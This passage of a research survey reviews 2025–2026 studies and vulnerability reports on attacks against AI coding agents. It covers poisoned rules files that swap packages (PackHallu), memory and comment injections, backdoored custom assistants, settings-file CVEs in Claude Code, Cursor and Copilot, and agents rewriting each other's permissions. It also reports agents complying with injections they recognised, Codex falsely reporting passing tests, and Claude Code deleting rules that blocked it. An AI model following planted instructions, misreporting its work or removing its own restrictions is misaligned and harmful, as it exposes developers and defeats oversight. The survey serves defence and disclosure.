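The Rules File Backdoor added a network call. The weak encryption in the table is ECB mode, from *Insecure Coding Preferences in Long-Term Memory* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). ChatGPT normally chose a safer mode, but it switched to ECB and dropped its security warnings once its memory contained a preference for ECB "for debugging convenience".

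*CodePoisonRAG* (2026) describes an attacker who plants sample code in a collection that a model searches for examples. In an example of missing validation, the poisoned sample only trims the spaces around a file name, whereas the safe version checks the name before using it. The attacker can also add comments that wrongly describe the code as secure.

### PackHallu: replacing a package through a rules file

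The largest experiment on altered code uses swapped dependencies. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) call their method PackHallu in *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files*. Package hallucination usually means a model invents the name of a package that doesn't exist, but in this attack the rules file supplies the name.

The attacker publishes a rules file with a planted passage on a site where developers share such files. The attacker also publishes a malicious package on a public registry such as PyPI, the main collection of Python packages. A developer downloads the rules file and asks her agent for ordinary code. The agent imports the attacker's package instead of a well-known one, and it can do harm when the code runs. The attacker doesn't know which agent or model the developer will use, or for what task.

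However, the attacker can test wordings on a local model first. PackHallu starts from a plain request to use one package in place of another. It uses a model to find weaknesses in the wording, suggest a strategy and write new versions. It then tries each version on ten sample tasks and keeps the best five for the next round, repeating this for 20 rounds. A full search took 24 to 30 hours on at most two graphics cards.

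The examples Wang and colleagues print present the swap as a compulsory migration, partly in capital letters. Similarly, in AIShellJack, a heading that marked a step as mandatory was enough to get Cursor to comply. The plain request, repeated three times, succeeded in only about 14% of cases, based on an average of the paper's figures.

To avoid harming real users, the researchers built ten stand-in packages and hosted them on a local registry that worked like PyPI. Each had the original package's name with `_hl` added at the end, offered the same functions, and printed a harmless message. The researchers didn't install the packages in advance, so the agent had to download them.

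Wang and colleagues used two measures:

- The first is the share of tasks in which the agent's code imported the malicious package, out of those in which it would normally have imported the original.
- The second also requires the code to run and call the malicious package, out of the tasks in which the agent's normal code ran successfully.

The averages were 79.29% and 67.68% across five packages and five open-weight models, with 7 to 31 billion parameters, in the open-source agent OpenHands. All the agents in the study ran in auto-approve modes, so nobody had to confirm the download.

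These averages describe a favourable case for the attacker, because the researchers ran the search on the same agent and model that they then attacked. The paper's claim of a fivefold improvement is also generous, because it compares PackHallu with an attack built from standard prompt-injection phrases, which averaged 14.99% on the first measure. An older automated search called TAP averaged about 45% in the same results, so PackHallu did less than twice as well as its best competitor.

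### Other agents, models and tasks

Wang and colleagues also took planted text from a search run on OpenHands with one Qwen model and tried it on other agents, which is closer to a real attacker's situation. The ranges in the table below cover five packages.

| Test | Package imported | Code ran and called it |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor, model chosen automatically | 69–98% | 66–98% |
| Cursor with Composer 2.5 | 81–96% | 79–93% |
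| OpenCode with DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 75–94% | 29–63% |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | 31–59% | 31–58% |
| Different tasks: data science | 53.33% | 45.00% |
| Different tasks: refactoring whole repositories | 18.60% | 16.28% |

The refactoring result matters most, because much everyday programming involves changing an existing project. It is also the least precise, because it rests on only eight of 43 tasks (18.60%). Wang and colleagues suggest that the planted text has less influence when the agent is also reading a lot of code. In a typical task written from scratch, the text made up 1% of the model's input. A simpler reason may also be that the files in an existing project already import the genuine package, so an agent can leave those lines alone, whereas in a new program it has to choose a package name.

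In OpenHands, more capable models complied more often. The researchers measured capability as the share of tasks an agent solved when not under attack. The small Qwen2.5-Coder-7B imported the malicious package in 23% to 50% of cases, depending on the package, compared with 95% to 100% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Wang and colleagues think that stronger models follow a rules file more faithfully. The results of the classroom experiment with invisible characters were consistent with this.

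Capability explains only part of the difference in compliance. GPT-5.5 complied in 98% of cases for pandas, a package for handling tables of data, but in only 39% for numpy, which handles numerical calculations. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 resisted better than the other agents in the table. When the researchers kept the model the same and changed the agent, they found almost no relationship between capability and compliance. How the vendor trains the model and how the agent presents the file to it probably matter too.

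More popular packages were generally harder to replace, perhaps because models have seen them more often in training. This pattern is tentative because it is based on only five packages, and the numpy figures are not entirely reliable. For the same agent and model, the paper gives a numpy rate of 81.82% in two places and 24.68% in another, without explaining the difference.

### Eighty-seven Claude Code runs

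The researchers read the complete records of 87 runs of the numpy attack on Claude Code, including the model's displayed reasoning. They describe these as all the numpy tasks, but elsewhere they list 267.

| What Claude Code did | Runs | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cited the planted rule as a requirement and complied | 22 | Attack succeeded |
| Complied without mentioning the rule | 2 | Attack succeeded |
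| Recognised the attack and complied anyway | 3 | Attack succeeded |
| Used the malicious package, then returned to numpy when the import failed | 33 | Attack failed |
| Recognised the attack and refused | 16 | Attack failed |
| Used numpy without mentioning the rule | 11 | Attack failed |

Claude Code was less cautious than the 31% success rate suggests. In the 33 runs with a failed import, it had already written the attacker's package into the program. It went back to numpy only because the package wasn't installed, and it didn't try to download it. Together with the 27 successes, this means Claude Code at first followed the planted rule in 60 of 87 runs, or 69%. An attacker who also got the package onto the developer's machine might do much better, but Wang and colleagues didn't test this.

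The paper includes an excerpt from one of the three runs in which Claude Code recognised the attack but still complied. In its reasoning, the model identified the rule as a prompt injection and decided to tell the user about the conflict, but its message didn't mention the problem and told her to install the malicious package. Wang and colleagues believe that the authority of the rules file overrode the model's suspicion. This is possible, but three runs can't establish the cause, and a model's written reasoning doesn't always reliably explain why it acted. SKILL-INJECT found a similar gap between what Opus 4.5 recognised as a reviewer and what it did as an agent.

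The open refusals helped the developer most. In one, Claude Code explained that it had used the real numpy and recommended checking CLAUDE.md for other suspicious instructions. The code was also safe in the 11 silent cases, but the developer would not have learned that her rules file was poisoned.

### Insecure instructions in comments and custom assistants

Two other 2026 experiments report high rates of insecure code, but neither used a rules file. In the first, *Hidden in the Comments*, Munir, Quinzan and Roberts (2026) gave ten open-weight models 700 small, unfinished web programs. Each contained a comment describing an insecure way to complete it, such as running any system command a visitor named. The models produced code with at least one weakness of medium severity or worse in 77.4% to 92.3% of cases, compared with 1.7% to 5.1% on 700 ordinary programming tasks.

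The comparison overstates the effect of a planted comment. The prompt asked the model to complete the parts marked by these comments, so following the insecure comment was the model's task. A developer's agent would normally have a separate request from its user and could notice that a comment conflicted with it. The two sets of tasks also differed. The insecure tasks all handled input from website visitors, where mistakes are easy to make, while most of the ordinary tasks offered little opportunity for a vulnerability. Munir and colleagues acknowledge both limits. They also cite Pearce and colleagues, who reported in 2022 that roughly 40% of GitHub Copilot's completions in security-relevant situations contained weaknesses with no attacker involved. The baseline for the web programs may therefore be well above 5%.

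The models had only 3 to 13 billion parameters and completed code rather than working as agents. One example in the paper suggests that larger models can have the same problem. DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused a direct request for code that would let visitors change administrative settings, but wrote it when the same request was in a comment. This example is an illustration and is not counted in the paper's results.

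The second experiment is about customised assistants, such as the custom GPTs that people share on ChatGPT. The builder of such an assistant writes instructions that its users normally can't see. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Customized LLMs for Coding*, assume that the builder is the attacker. The hidden instructions tell the model to behave normally unless the input contains a certain trigger, and then to write insecure code. In their tool, ARIA, one model drafts the instructions and repeatedly revises them, while the target model checks whether they look suspicious, still let the assistant do its normal job and produce the flaw. Each search for instructions cost between $0.41 and $23.21.

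The researchers tested Mistral-Large, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet. When the trigger was present, the assistants wrote vulnerable code in an average of 88.7% of cases for cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's script runs in another visitor's browser, and 57.5% for SQL injection, in which text that a visitor enters can alter a database query. A program counted successes by looking for a pattern in the code, and nobody tried to exploit the flaws. The trigger had almost no effect when the instructions were clean, so the hidden instructions were responsible.

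The poisoned assistants also still did their normal work well. In the cross-site scripting experiment, 71.5% of the programs they wrote for ordinary requests passed all tests on the first attempt, compared with 68.8% for clean assistants. A customer who tried one on a few ordinary requests would probably have no reason to distrust it.

Custom instructions resemble a rules file because they apply to every request and the user may not know what they contain. But the user can't open them, and they are in the system role, whereas Codex and Claude Code put instruction files in the less trusted user role. The results show that standing instructions can make a model write insecure code, but the rates may not apply to AGENTS.md.

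### Advice against defensive checks

Most Python programmers know numpy and would notice `numpy_hl` at the top of a file. A real attacker would choose a more believable name, but the experiment used only names with that suffix. A team could also catch a renamed package automatically by comparing the imports in new code with a list of approved packages. Missing validation leaves no strange name to find, so trying to make an agent omit it would better test whether a poisoned rules file can do lasting damage.

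The only experiment of this kind is in *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files*, for which Santos de Moura, Güler and Noller (2026) planted instruction files that discouraged defensive checks in C and C++ code. They know of no earlier work that planted such a file and then ran both functional and security tests on the code an agent wrote while working in a repository. They wrote two versions of the file for each of 12 classes of weakness, one recommending that the agent leave out the checks and one insisting that it do so. In both versions, they argued that internal code should trust the data it receives, and they did not mention security.

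In each of 36 tasks, the agents had to fill a gap in the code of a real open-source project. The researchers ran each task once without a file and once with each version of the file. They counted the result as secure if the code compiled and an input known to crash the flawed program no longer triggered an error. They also ran the project's ordinary tests.

The files had no clear effect. Compared with runs without a file, the share of secure code changed by −8 to +6 percentage points, and it rose in four of the six comparisons. In 30 of 204 pairs of runs, only one of the two results was secure. The secure result came from the run with the file in 15 of those pairs and from the run without it in the other 15.

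This is encouraging, but the experiment was too small to rule out a real effect. With one run per task, Santos de Moura and colleagues could not distinguish a change of fewer than six of the 36 tasks (17 percentage points) from chance. The experiment could have missed a file that made an agent's code insecure in an extra tenth of cases. The researchers plan to repeat each task at least three times in a larger study.

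| Study | Where the text was | Flaw | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Rules file | Swapped package | Imported in 79.29% of cases on average; 18.60% in repository refactoring |
| Santos de Moura and colleagues | Instruction file | Missing checks | Secure code changed by −8 to +6 points |
| Munir and colleagues | Comment that also set the task | Ten kinds of web weakness | 77.4–92.3% vulnerable |
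| Chen, Sun and colleagues | Hidden instructions of a custom assistant | Cross-site scripting; SQL injection | 88.7%; 57.5% with the trigger |
| Chen, Cheng and colleagues | Memory of a chat assistant | Insecure pattern matched to each task | Vulnerable code rose by 2.7–50.3 points |

The last study involved no attacker. The researchers told ChatGPT, Gemini, Qwen and Grok to remember an insecure preference, as a developer might while fixing a bug, and then asked for code in new sessions. Like a rules file, the preference kept affecting the code, and the researchers found it difficult to overwrite through normal conversation.

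The studies that found large effects used specific instructions, such as to use a particular package or carry out the task in an insecure way. Santos de Moura and colleagues instead gave the agents a general argument against checks and left them to apply it. Agents may follow precise instructions more readily than principles, which would explain much of the difference in effects, but this is a guess because the studies also used different models and tasks. No published experiment appears to have put a precise but inconspicuous request, such as a preference for ECB mode, into a rules file and then tested the security of the agent's code.

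### Passing tests and incomplete summaries

Ordinary tests are poor at finding these flaws because they mostly check that a program does what it should. In every condition of the experiment on missing checks, 80% to 92% of the agents' code passed the project's tests, although some of it was insecure. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes the same problem without an attacker. In 41 of its 170 cases the agent introduced a new vulnerability, and in ten it wrote a password, signing key or similar secret directly into the code. The rest of the login code in those ten cases was often correct, which makes the mistake easy to overlook.

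Automated code checkers also miss many vulnerable programs. Munir and colleagues ran three on the insecure web programs. Bandit, a common Python scanner, flagged 21.4% of the vulnerable ones, a tool that traces untrusted input through the program flagged 32.1%, and a small language model flagged 71.0%. Even combined, the three missed 21.6%. These figures are approximate because the researchers decided which programs were vulnerable mainly by combining the results of these three tools and two others.

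Depending on the product, the agent's own account of its work can help a developer find the problem. In the experiment on missing checks, Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 named the planted file in about two thirds of its final messages. In one, it explained that it had left out extra checks because of an instruction in CLAUDE.md, and warned that a malformed input could still cause an error. The code was insecure, but a developer who read the message would have known where to look.

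OpenCode often mentioned the file in its reasoning but rarely in its final messages. In 18 sessions its reasoning described the file as an attack, but only four of those sessions' final messages mentioned the file. In the study of chat assistants, ChatGPT referred to its stored preference in only 2.3% of cases and Gemini in 10.3%. Recognising the file as an attack didn't reliably protect the code either. With the more forceful file, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash called the instruction adversarial in one task and decided to disregard it, but still wrote insecure code.

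A rules file can also make an agent's report misleading when nobody intends harm. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested four coding agents with a harmless one-page rules file written for the study. Codex's score on a set of hidden tests fell from 99.0% without the file to 67.7% with it, while the other three agents' scores changed by less than 2.5 points. In 11 of 36 steps, Codex reported that the task was complete and all its tests passed, although its code failed more than half of the hidden tests.

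## Vulnerability reports: settings that run commands and agents that rewrite them

Unlike a planted instruction, a malicious setting takes effect whatever the model does. In 2025 and 2026, security researchers found that several coding agents acted on a project's settings before the developer had approved them. They also found that some agents followed planted instructions to edit their own settings, which gave the agents permissions the developer had withheld. Vendors patched these flaws, but similar ones kept appearing.

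### Three flaws in Claude Code

*Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) describes three flaws that the security company Check Point found in Claude Code. In each case, the attacker puts a settings file in a project, and the victim copies the project and starts Claude Code in its folder.

To demonstrate the first flaw, the researchers wrote a hook that opened the computer's calculator at the start of a session, a common harmless way to prove that a command has run. Claude Code showed its trust prompt, which mentioned that it might execute files "with your permission". When they accepted, the calculator opened at once. They had expected a second prompt, because Claude Code normally asked before it ran a shell command. They then replaced the calculator with a command that gave an attacker remote control of the machine.

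The developer had accepted the prompt without being told that commands from the project would run immediately. Anthropic's fix was a clearer warning, which helps a developer who reads it and can judge the project, but the hook still runs if she accepts.

The new warning also covered MCP servers, so Donenfeld and Vanunu looked for a way to start one without the user's consent. Claude Code had two settings that approved a project's MCP servers in advance, so that each new member of a team didn't have to. A project could include these settings, which let an attacker declare a server and approve it. This time the calculator opened on top of the trust prompt, before anyone could answer it. Anthropic changed Claude Code so that no server starts until the user approves it, whatever the project's settings contain.

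The third flaw, CVE-2026-21852, could leak a user's API key without running a command. A project's settings could change `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL`, the variable that determines where Claude Code sends its requests to the model. The researchers routed these requests through a tool for inspecting network traffic and saw that Claude Code sent several before they had answered the trust prompt. Each contained their full API key, the secret Anthropic uses to identify and bill a customer. An attacker who put their own address in the settings would have received the key as soon as the victim started Claude Code.

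A stolen key could expose more than one person's account. Anthropic's customers can group keys into a workspace with shared file storage. The storage service doesn't let anyone download user-uploaded files, but Donenfeld and Vanunu got around this by asking Claude to copy one. The service treated the copy as Claude's output and let them download it. An attacker with one developer's key could therefore read her whole team's files in that workspace, and could also delete them.

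Since the fix, Claude Code sends no requests until the user accepts the trust prompt. A developer who accepts the prompt for a malicious project would presumably still send her key to the attacker's address, unless she had noticed the setting first.

Anthropic fixed the three flaws 36, 19 and 61 days after Check Point reported them, and Check Point published the details in February 2026, after all the fixes were out. A month later, the vulnerability database OSV (2026) listed another Claude Code flaw, CVE-2026-33068, which could put a user into a permissive mode without showing the trust prompt. Holding everything back until the user consents is a sound rule, but the vendor has to apply it to every setting the software reads at startup, including any the vendor adds later.

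### Cursor: approval by name, and settings that overrode the user's

Cursor required approval before it started a new MCP server, but only once. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025) explain in *CVE-2025-54136* that Cursor linked the approval to the server's name, not to the command that started it. An attacker could add a server with a harmless command, wait for a colleague to approve it, and then change the command. Cursor would then run the new command silently every time the colleague opened the project.

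This attacker needs permission to change a shared project, or access to the file on the victim's own machine, according to Cursor's advisory, quoted in The Hacker News' *Cursor AI Code Editor Vulnerability* (2025). The flaw would therefore be more useful to a dishonest colleague, or someone who had taken over a colleague's account, than to a stranger. It also works against a careful developer, because the command was harmless when she checked it.

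Cursor released a fix 13 days after the report, without mentioning the flaw in its release notes. Check Point's tests showed that any change to a server's configuration, even an added space, now triggers a new approval prompt. But the approval still covers only the configuration. If the approved command starts a script stored in the project, an attacker could presumably rewrite the script and leave the configuration alone, though Charikov and colleagues don't report testing this.

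Cursor's command-line version repeated a mistake from Claude Code. It started a project's MCP server immediately and without warning, according to *CVE-2025-64109* (2025) from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute.

Another flaw in the command-line version, CVE-2025-61592, let a project's settings override some of the developer's own (MITRE, 2025). An attacker needed both a settings file to permit shell commands and a rules file to get the model to run one. JFrog, whose researcher found the flaw, describes the same combination in *Cursor CLI Untrusted Project RCE* (2025).

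This attack was less certain than a hook because the model still had to follow the planted rule. But many experiments depend on auto-approval already being on, as it was when Cursor followed most of the commands planted in AIShellJack's rules files. Here the attacker could supply that permission along with the rule.

### How Copilot turned off its own confirmations

In all these cases, the attacker wrote the malicious setting. Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot* shows how Copilot could write it instead. In mid-2025, Copilot's agent in the editor Visual Studio Code could create and change project files without asking, and it saved the changes without holding them for review. The editor read some of its settings from `.vscode/settings.json`, a file in the project. One experimental setting turned off all of Copilot's confirmations.

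Johann Rehberger combined these features in an attack now listed as CVE-2025-53773:

1. The attacker plants an instruction in something Copilot will read, such as a source file, a web page or a GitHub issue.
2. Copilot follows the instruction and adds the auto-approve setting to the project's settings file, creating the file if necessary.
3. The editor applies the setting at once, so Copilot no longer asks before it acts.
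4. The planted text tells Copilot to run a terminal command, and Copilot runs it.

In the demonstration, the developer asked Copilot about a source file and the calculator opened. Rehberger also used the attack to connect the machine to a server from which he could control it.

Copilot could use its permission to edit files to gain permission to run any command. The confirmation for commands was supposed to be a separate barrier, but it depended on a file that Copilot could edit. Every coding agent needs permission to edit files, and many developers grant it freely because they can undo an edit.

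The attack worked only if the model complied with the request to change the setting and then with the command. Rehberger also tried it with invisible characters. This version succeeded several times but was unreliable, because models often refused and the editor marked the characters. He warns that such an attack could become a virus, with each infected machine adding the planted text to more projects, but he doesn't report building one.

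Rehberger reported the flaw on 29 June 2025, and Microsoft released a fix in August. Microsoft told him it already knew about the flaw, and he credits two other researchers who found it independently. That suggests it wasn't especially hard to find.

Rehberger told Microsoft that, besides changing the auto-approve setting, Copilot could write to `.vscode/tasks.json`, which defines commands for the editor to run, and add its own MCP servers. He argues that a person should ideally approve every change before the agent saves it. That would close all these routes, but it would slow down ordinary work and lead some developers to approve edits without reading them.

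Confirmation remains an important part of GitHub's approach. The Stack quotes GitHub researcher Michael Stepankin as writing that developers still had to monitor the model's actions carefully. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted his test attacks best, but he could still trick it reliably.

### New files and different spellings

A narrower fix is to require approval only for edits to sensitive files. Cursor already required approval before the agent changed an existing dotfile (a file whose name starts with a dot, as many settings files' names do), but not before it created a new one, according to MITRE's *Cursor Agent is vulnerable to prompt injection via MCP Special Files* (2025).

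Planted text could therefore get the agent to create `.cursor/mcp.json` in any project that didn't have one and declare a malicious server there. Liu and colleagues give the example of a message in a public Slack channel that the agent reads when asked for a summary. The attacker in that case never touches the project. SecurityWeek, citing Aim Labs, the company that found the flaw, reports that Cursor saved the suggested edit and started the server before the user had accepted it, so rejecting the edit would not have prevented the server from starting.

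Cursor closed this gap in version 1.3.9, but its file protection had other gaps. Geordie AI's *Technical Advisory* lists five more Cursor flaws, disclosed in October 2025. In one, CVE-2025-59944, an attacker could get past the protection by changing the capitalization of a file's name. Windows and Mac computers usually treat `.Cursor` and `.cursor` as the same name, so a check that treats them as different can miss a protected file. Another flaw involved Cursor's command-line agent changing files.

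A list of protected files is a sensible default because it is easy to implement and rarely interrupts ordinary work. It fails if the vendor misses even one file, alternative spelling of a file's name, or way of writing to the disk. The vendor also has to update the list whenever a feature reads a new settings file.

### What a CVE entry records

A CVE entry identifies a flaw in particular versions of a product, so a team can use it to check whether it has installed the fix. The severity scores below run from 0 to 10 and are based on how much damage a flaw could do and how easily an attacker could exploit it. Neither the entry nor the score measures how often attackers have used the flaw.

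| Flaw | Product | What went wrong | Fixed | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GHSA-ph6w-f82w-28w6 | Claude Code | A project's hook ran without a specific warning | August 2025 | – |
| CVE-2025-59536 | Claude Code | MCP servers started before consent | September 2025, version 1.0.111 | 8.7 |
| CVE-2026-21852 | Claude Code | The API key went to an address chosen by the project | December 2025, version 2.0.65 | 5.3 |
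| CVE-2025-54136 | Cursor | An old approval covered a new command | July 2025, version 1.3 | 7.2 |
| CVE-2025-54135 | Cursor | The agent could create a settings file without approval | By August 2025, version 1.3.9 | 8.6 |
| CVE-2025-64109 | Cursor command line | MCP servers started without a warning | Version 2025.09.17-25b418f | 8.8 |
| CVE-2025-61592 | Cursor command line | A project's settings overrode the user's | Version 2025.09.17-25b418f | 8.8 |
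| CVE-2025-53773 | GitHub Copilot | The agent could turn off its own confirmations | August 2025 | High |

The months for Claude Code come from Check Point. The version numbers and scores come from The Hacker News (2026), which dates the fixed versions slightly later than Check Point does.

The US cybersecurity agency CISA adds an assessment to many CVE records, including whether it knows of any exploitation. It entered "none" for CVE-2025-54135, CVE-2025-61592 and, in the record published by MITRE (2026), CVE-2026-21852. But it made each assessment on the day the flaw became public, so these entries can't rule out later attacks. They are also weak evidence about earlier attacks, because a developer whose API key leaked before she saw any prompt would probably have noticed nothing to report.

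The entries can also be hard to interpret. Tenable's *CVE-2025-53773* repeats the official description of the Copilot flaw, a single sentence about command injection that doesn't mention settings. GCVE lists Visual Studio 2022 as affected, although Rehberger demonstrated the attack in Visual Studio Code, a different editor. Liu and colleagues discuss what appears to be the same attack under another number, CVE-2025-62222. A security team that searched only by CVE number could miss the finder's explanation of how the attack works.

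### One agent rewriting another's settings

Protecting an agent's settings doesn't help much if another agent can change them. Many developers use several agents on the same project, for example to have one review another's code. Embrace The Red's *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation* describes how planted text got Copilot to add a malicious server to Claude Code's MCP configuration. The server would start when the developer next used Claude Code. Copilot could also write to CLAUDE.md and Gemini CLI's settings.

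Microsoft decided the issue wasn't severe enough for an immediate fix. The decision is understandable, since Copilot had only written a project file, as it is meant to, and another company's product then acted on it. But it leaves nobody clearly responsible. To prevent this, Copilot's makers would have to track every other agent's settings files, while Anthropic can't tell from a settings file who wrote it.

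Rehberger suggests that agents should at least ask before writing to any file or folder whose name starts with a dot. This would cover most settings files without a separate list for each product, but not AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, whose names don't start with a dot.

Commenting on Rehberger's attack, Willison (2025) wrote that sensible agents had by then locked down their own settings, but that running several agents made those settings vulnerable again. A March 2026 test in *Privilege Escalation via Confused Deputies in Coding Agents* (Kaplan, 2026) supports this view. Claude Code and Codex generally refused to weaken their own settings but would weaken each other's.

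Kaplan first put both instructions, one for each agent, in a single file, but the agents tended to recognise the attack. He then put the instruction to change Claude Code's settings in AGENTS.md, which Codex read, and the instruction to change Codex's settings in CLAUDE.md, which Claude Code read. Each agent saw a request to write a file for some other program, and complied. The new settings removed the need for approval and turned off the sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files and networks an agent can reach. Kaplan gives no success rate.

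Claude Code's later support for AGENTS.md wouldn't change this by default, because the project also has a CLAUDE.md.

Codex's sandbox didn't prevent the attack. It made Codex's own configuration folder read-only but left the rest of the project, including Claude Code's settings file, writable so that the agent could write code. The developer would also have little chance to object later, since she would probably have already accepted the trust prompt for her own project.

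Kaplan distinguishes between a refusal by the model and a limit that the software enforces. The refusals were fairly new, as a slightly older version of Codex had changed its own settings without refusing. An attacker may be able to talk a model out of refusing, but that wouldn't let the model write to a read-only folder. Organisations can go further with managed settings, which an administrator stores outside the project and a project's files can't override. As of March 2026, an administrator had to set these up separately for each agent, and neither Claude Code nor Codex came with strict ones.

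Agents can also change their own permissions without being attacked. In *Claude Code's Helpful Escalation of Privileges* (lpci), a user describes how Claude Code deleted two rules from its settings that blocked it from publishing code, published the code, and then offered to restore the rules. This is one person's account, but it shows why a model can't be relied on to keep its own restrictions in place, because it may treat removing an obstacle as part of the task. Codex also changed its own settings in an incident involving a Downloads folder.

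### Twelve agents compared

Most vulnerability reports cover one product and one attack route. Li and colleagues looked for all the routes in 12 agents, not including Cursor or Copilot. They call an attack "context privilege escalation" when it moves text from a less trusted place to a more trusted one. For example, if text on a web page causes the agent to copy it into an instruction file, the agent gives that text more authority in the next session. Text can also move from one project to the user's home folder, where it affects every project.

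The table below shows where some of the agents keep their settings, and which files they reload or act on during a session. All the settings files listed are inside the project except Cline's.

| Agent | Settings file | Reloaded or acted on during a session |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | `.codex/config.toml` | New or changed skills in its skill folders |
| Claude Code | `.claude/settings.json`, `.claude/settings.local.json`, `.mcp.json` | New or changed skills; commands inside a skill when the agent uses it |
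| Gemini CLI | `.gemini/settings.json` | All the project's GEMINI.md files, each time the agent saves a memory |
| Aider | `.aider.conf.yml` | Specially marked comments in source files, if the user has turned on file watching |
| Cline | `globalState.json`, in the home folder | Its instruction files, at every call to the model |

The paper's Cline demonstration resembles the Copilot attack but didn't require the model to follow the planted text. A maintainer asked Cline to check a GitHub issue and told it to print any prompt injection instead of following it. He had allowed Cline to read and edit files but not to run commands. The model detected the injection and printed it. But Cline identifies tool calls by searching the model's output for certain tags, and the printed text contained those tags, so Cline treated it as a tool call and wrote two files.

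One was a rules file with instructions to accept the attacker's pull requests without review. The other replaced Cline's settings and turned on automatic approval for commands and MCP tools. According to Li and colleagues, a second issue could then have made Cline run any command without approval. Better training wouldn't have prevented this, because the model had done what the user asked.

A Gemini CLI demonstration shows how planted text can outlast the project it came from. A user checked the obvious instruction files, then ran the agent in a sandbox. The attacker had put another GEMINI.md deep in a build folder, and Gemini CLI loaded it at launch. It contained an instruction to save a memory for all projects. The memory tool could write to the user's home folder despite the sandbox, so the saved instruction would remain even if the user deleted the project.

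In a third case, planted text passed through two agents. Claude Code read a malicious commit message and, while tidying up a JavaScript file, added a comment marked for Aider. Aider, which was watching the project's files, treated the comment as a request and added a permission for shell commands to Claude Code's settings. Even in auto-approve mode, each agent asked before changing its own settings, but this protection didn't stop Aider from changing Claude Code's.

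The other ten agents didn't ask, which doesn't fit Willison's remark that sensible agents had locked down their own settings. This may be partly because auto-approve mode switches off the protections he had in mind. Codex, for example, is one of the ten, though Kaplan found its settings read-only in its default sandbox.

### How often text moved to a more trusted place

Li and colleagues built a tool that lists every source of text in an agent's input and pairs each less trusted source with each more trusted one. This produced 1,761 possible routes across the 12 agents. The tool tested each route in two rounds. First it planted a harmless instruction, such as adding a tag to the reply, in the less trusted source and checked whether the agent copied it to the more trusted one. Then it deleted the original, restarted the agent with an unrelated request, and checked whether the agent followed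 the copy.

| Agent and model | Routes | Copied to the more trusted source | Also followed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cline, GPT-5.5 | 103 | 91% | 78% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 102 | 80% | 64% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 51 | 78% | 78% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 127 | 72% | 63% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.6 | 51 | 71% | 61% |
| Aider, GPT-5.5 | 62 | 68% | 39% |
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.5 | 468 | 48% | 47% |

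With GPT-5.5, the agent copied the instruction in about three quarters of all the routes, and in just under 60% it also followed the copy. These totals depend heavily on a few agents, since OpenClaw alone accounts for more than a quarter of the routes. They also don't show how likely an attack is to succeed, because an attacker can choose the best route and a developer may never expose the others. The researchers regard the number of working routes as a minimum, because the tool used a simple template and a person could write more persuasive text. But a model that will add a tag to its reply might refuse to copy an instruction that weakens security. The paper doesn't give a separate rate for changes to permissions.

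Nearly two thirds of the 282 sources that the researchers confirmed reached the model in the system role, the most trusted one. Many of the 282 were undocumented. For instance, Claude Code put recent commit messages in the system role, and Gemini CLI, Qwen Code and Cline put the names of project files in the user role. A team can't review these sources if it doesn't know that the agent reads them. Li and colleagues therefore want vendors to publish a list of everything an agent loads, when it loads it, and how much authority it gets. The list would help administrators decide which files to protect, but it wouldn't block any attack.

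Li and colleagues reported their findings to the makers of all 12 agents. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged them, and Codex, Gemini CLI and Cline have released versions with mitigations. The paper doesn't specify which routes those versions close.

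## Surveys of repositories and marketplaces: how shared files spread

A poisoned file does nothing until it reaches somebody's project, but most experiments and vulnerability reports start with the file already in place. Other researchers have measured how many public projects contain instruction files, how much of the text in those files is copied, and how many skills in one marketplace are malicious.

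### From a template's author to a fork

Developers who don't want to write their own rules file can take one from a public collection. The best known, awesome-cursorrules, had more than 33,100 stars and 2,800 forks on GitHub when Liu and colleagues used its files in AIShellJack. Stars are bookmarks, so they indicate interest in the collection but don't measure how many people copied its rules. Websites such as cursor.directory also offer rules, some starter projects include an instruction file, and marketplaces offer skills. Liu and colleagues write that files from outside sources usually lack extensive security vetting, but they didn't measure this.

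If someone writes a rules file for TypeScript projects and submits it to a collection, several people could check it before it reaches other projects.

| Step | Who could check the file | What makes the check weak |
|---|---|---|
| The author submits it to a collection | The collection's maintainers | In early 2025, GitHub's pull-request pages didn't show hidden characters |
| A developer copies it into her project | The developer | She often adds it along with many other files |
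| The project accepts the change | A second contributor | Most small projects don't have one |
| A stranger forks the project | The owner of the fork | The file comes with everything else |

The best evidence on the middle steps is from *A Study of Cursorrules Files in GitHub Open Source Projects* (Sun, Akhoundali and colleagues, 2026). It covers 12,110 files named `.cursorrules`, Cursor's older format, from 11,427 repositories. Of the commits that added such a file, 60.7% changed more than ten files, and only 14.9% contained the rules file alone. Most of the repositories (68.5%) had a single maintainer, and 95.8% of the rules files had only one contributor. So in most cases, nobody but the person who added the file was likely to check it.

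About 41% of the files appeared within a day of their repository's creation, often within minutes. This is consistent with developers starting from a template, but Sun and colleagues didn't trace where the files came from.

In *Beyond the Prompt*, a study of 401 repositories with Cursor's newer rules format, Jiang and Nam (2025) traced some copying. They found text from awesome-cursorrules in several projects, and a line in Papermark copied from Trigger.dev, a tool Papermark depends on. The line requires one version of Trigger.dev's package. It is harmless, but the PackHallu attack used the same kind of instruction to require a switch to a named package. A reviewer can't reject such lines on sight, because real projects need them.

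Each of these examples covers a single step, and none of the studies cited here followed one file from its author to a fork.

A copied rules file keeps no link to its source. If a collection's maintainers delete a poisoned template, the copies stay in other people's projects. A project normally lists its dependencies by name and version, so a tool can warn about a bad one, but the project has no such list for pasted text. In Sun and colleagues' data, 67.3% of the files had never changed since being added.

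### How many projects have instruction files

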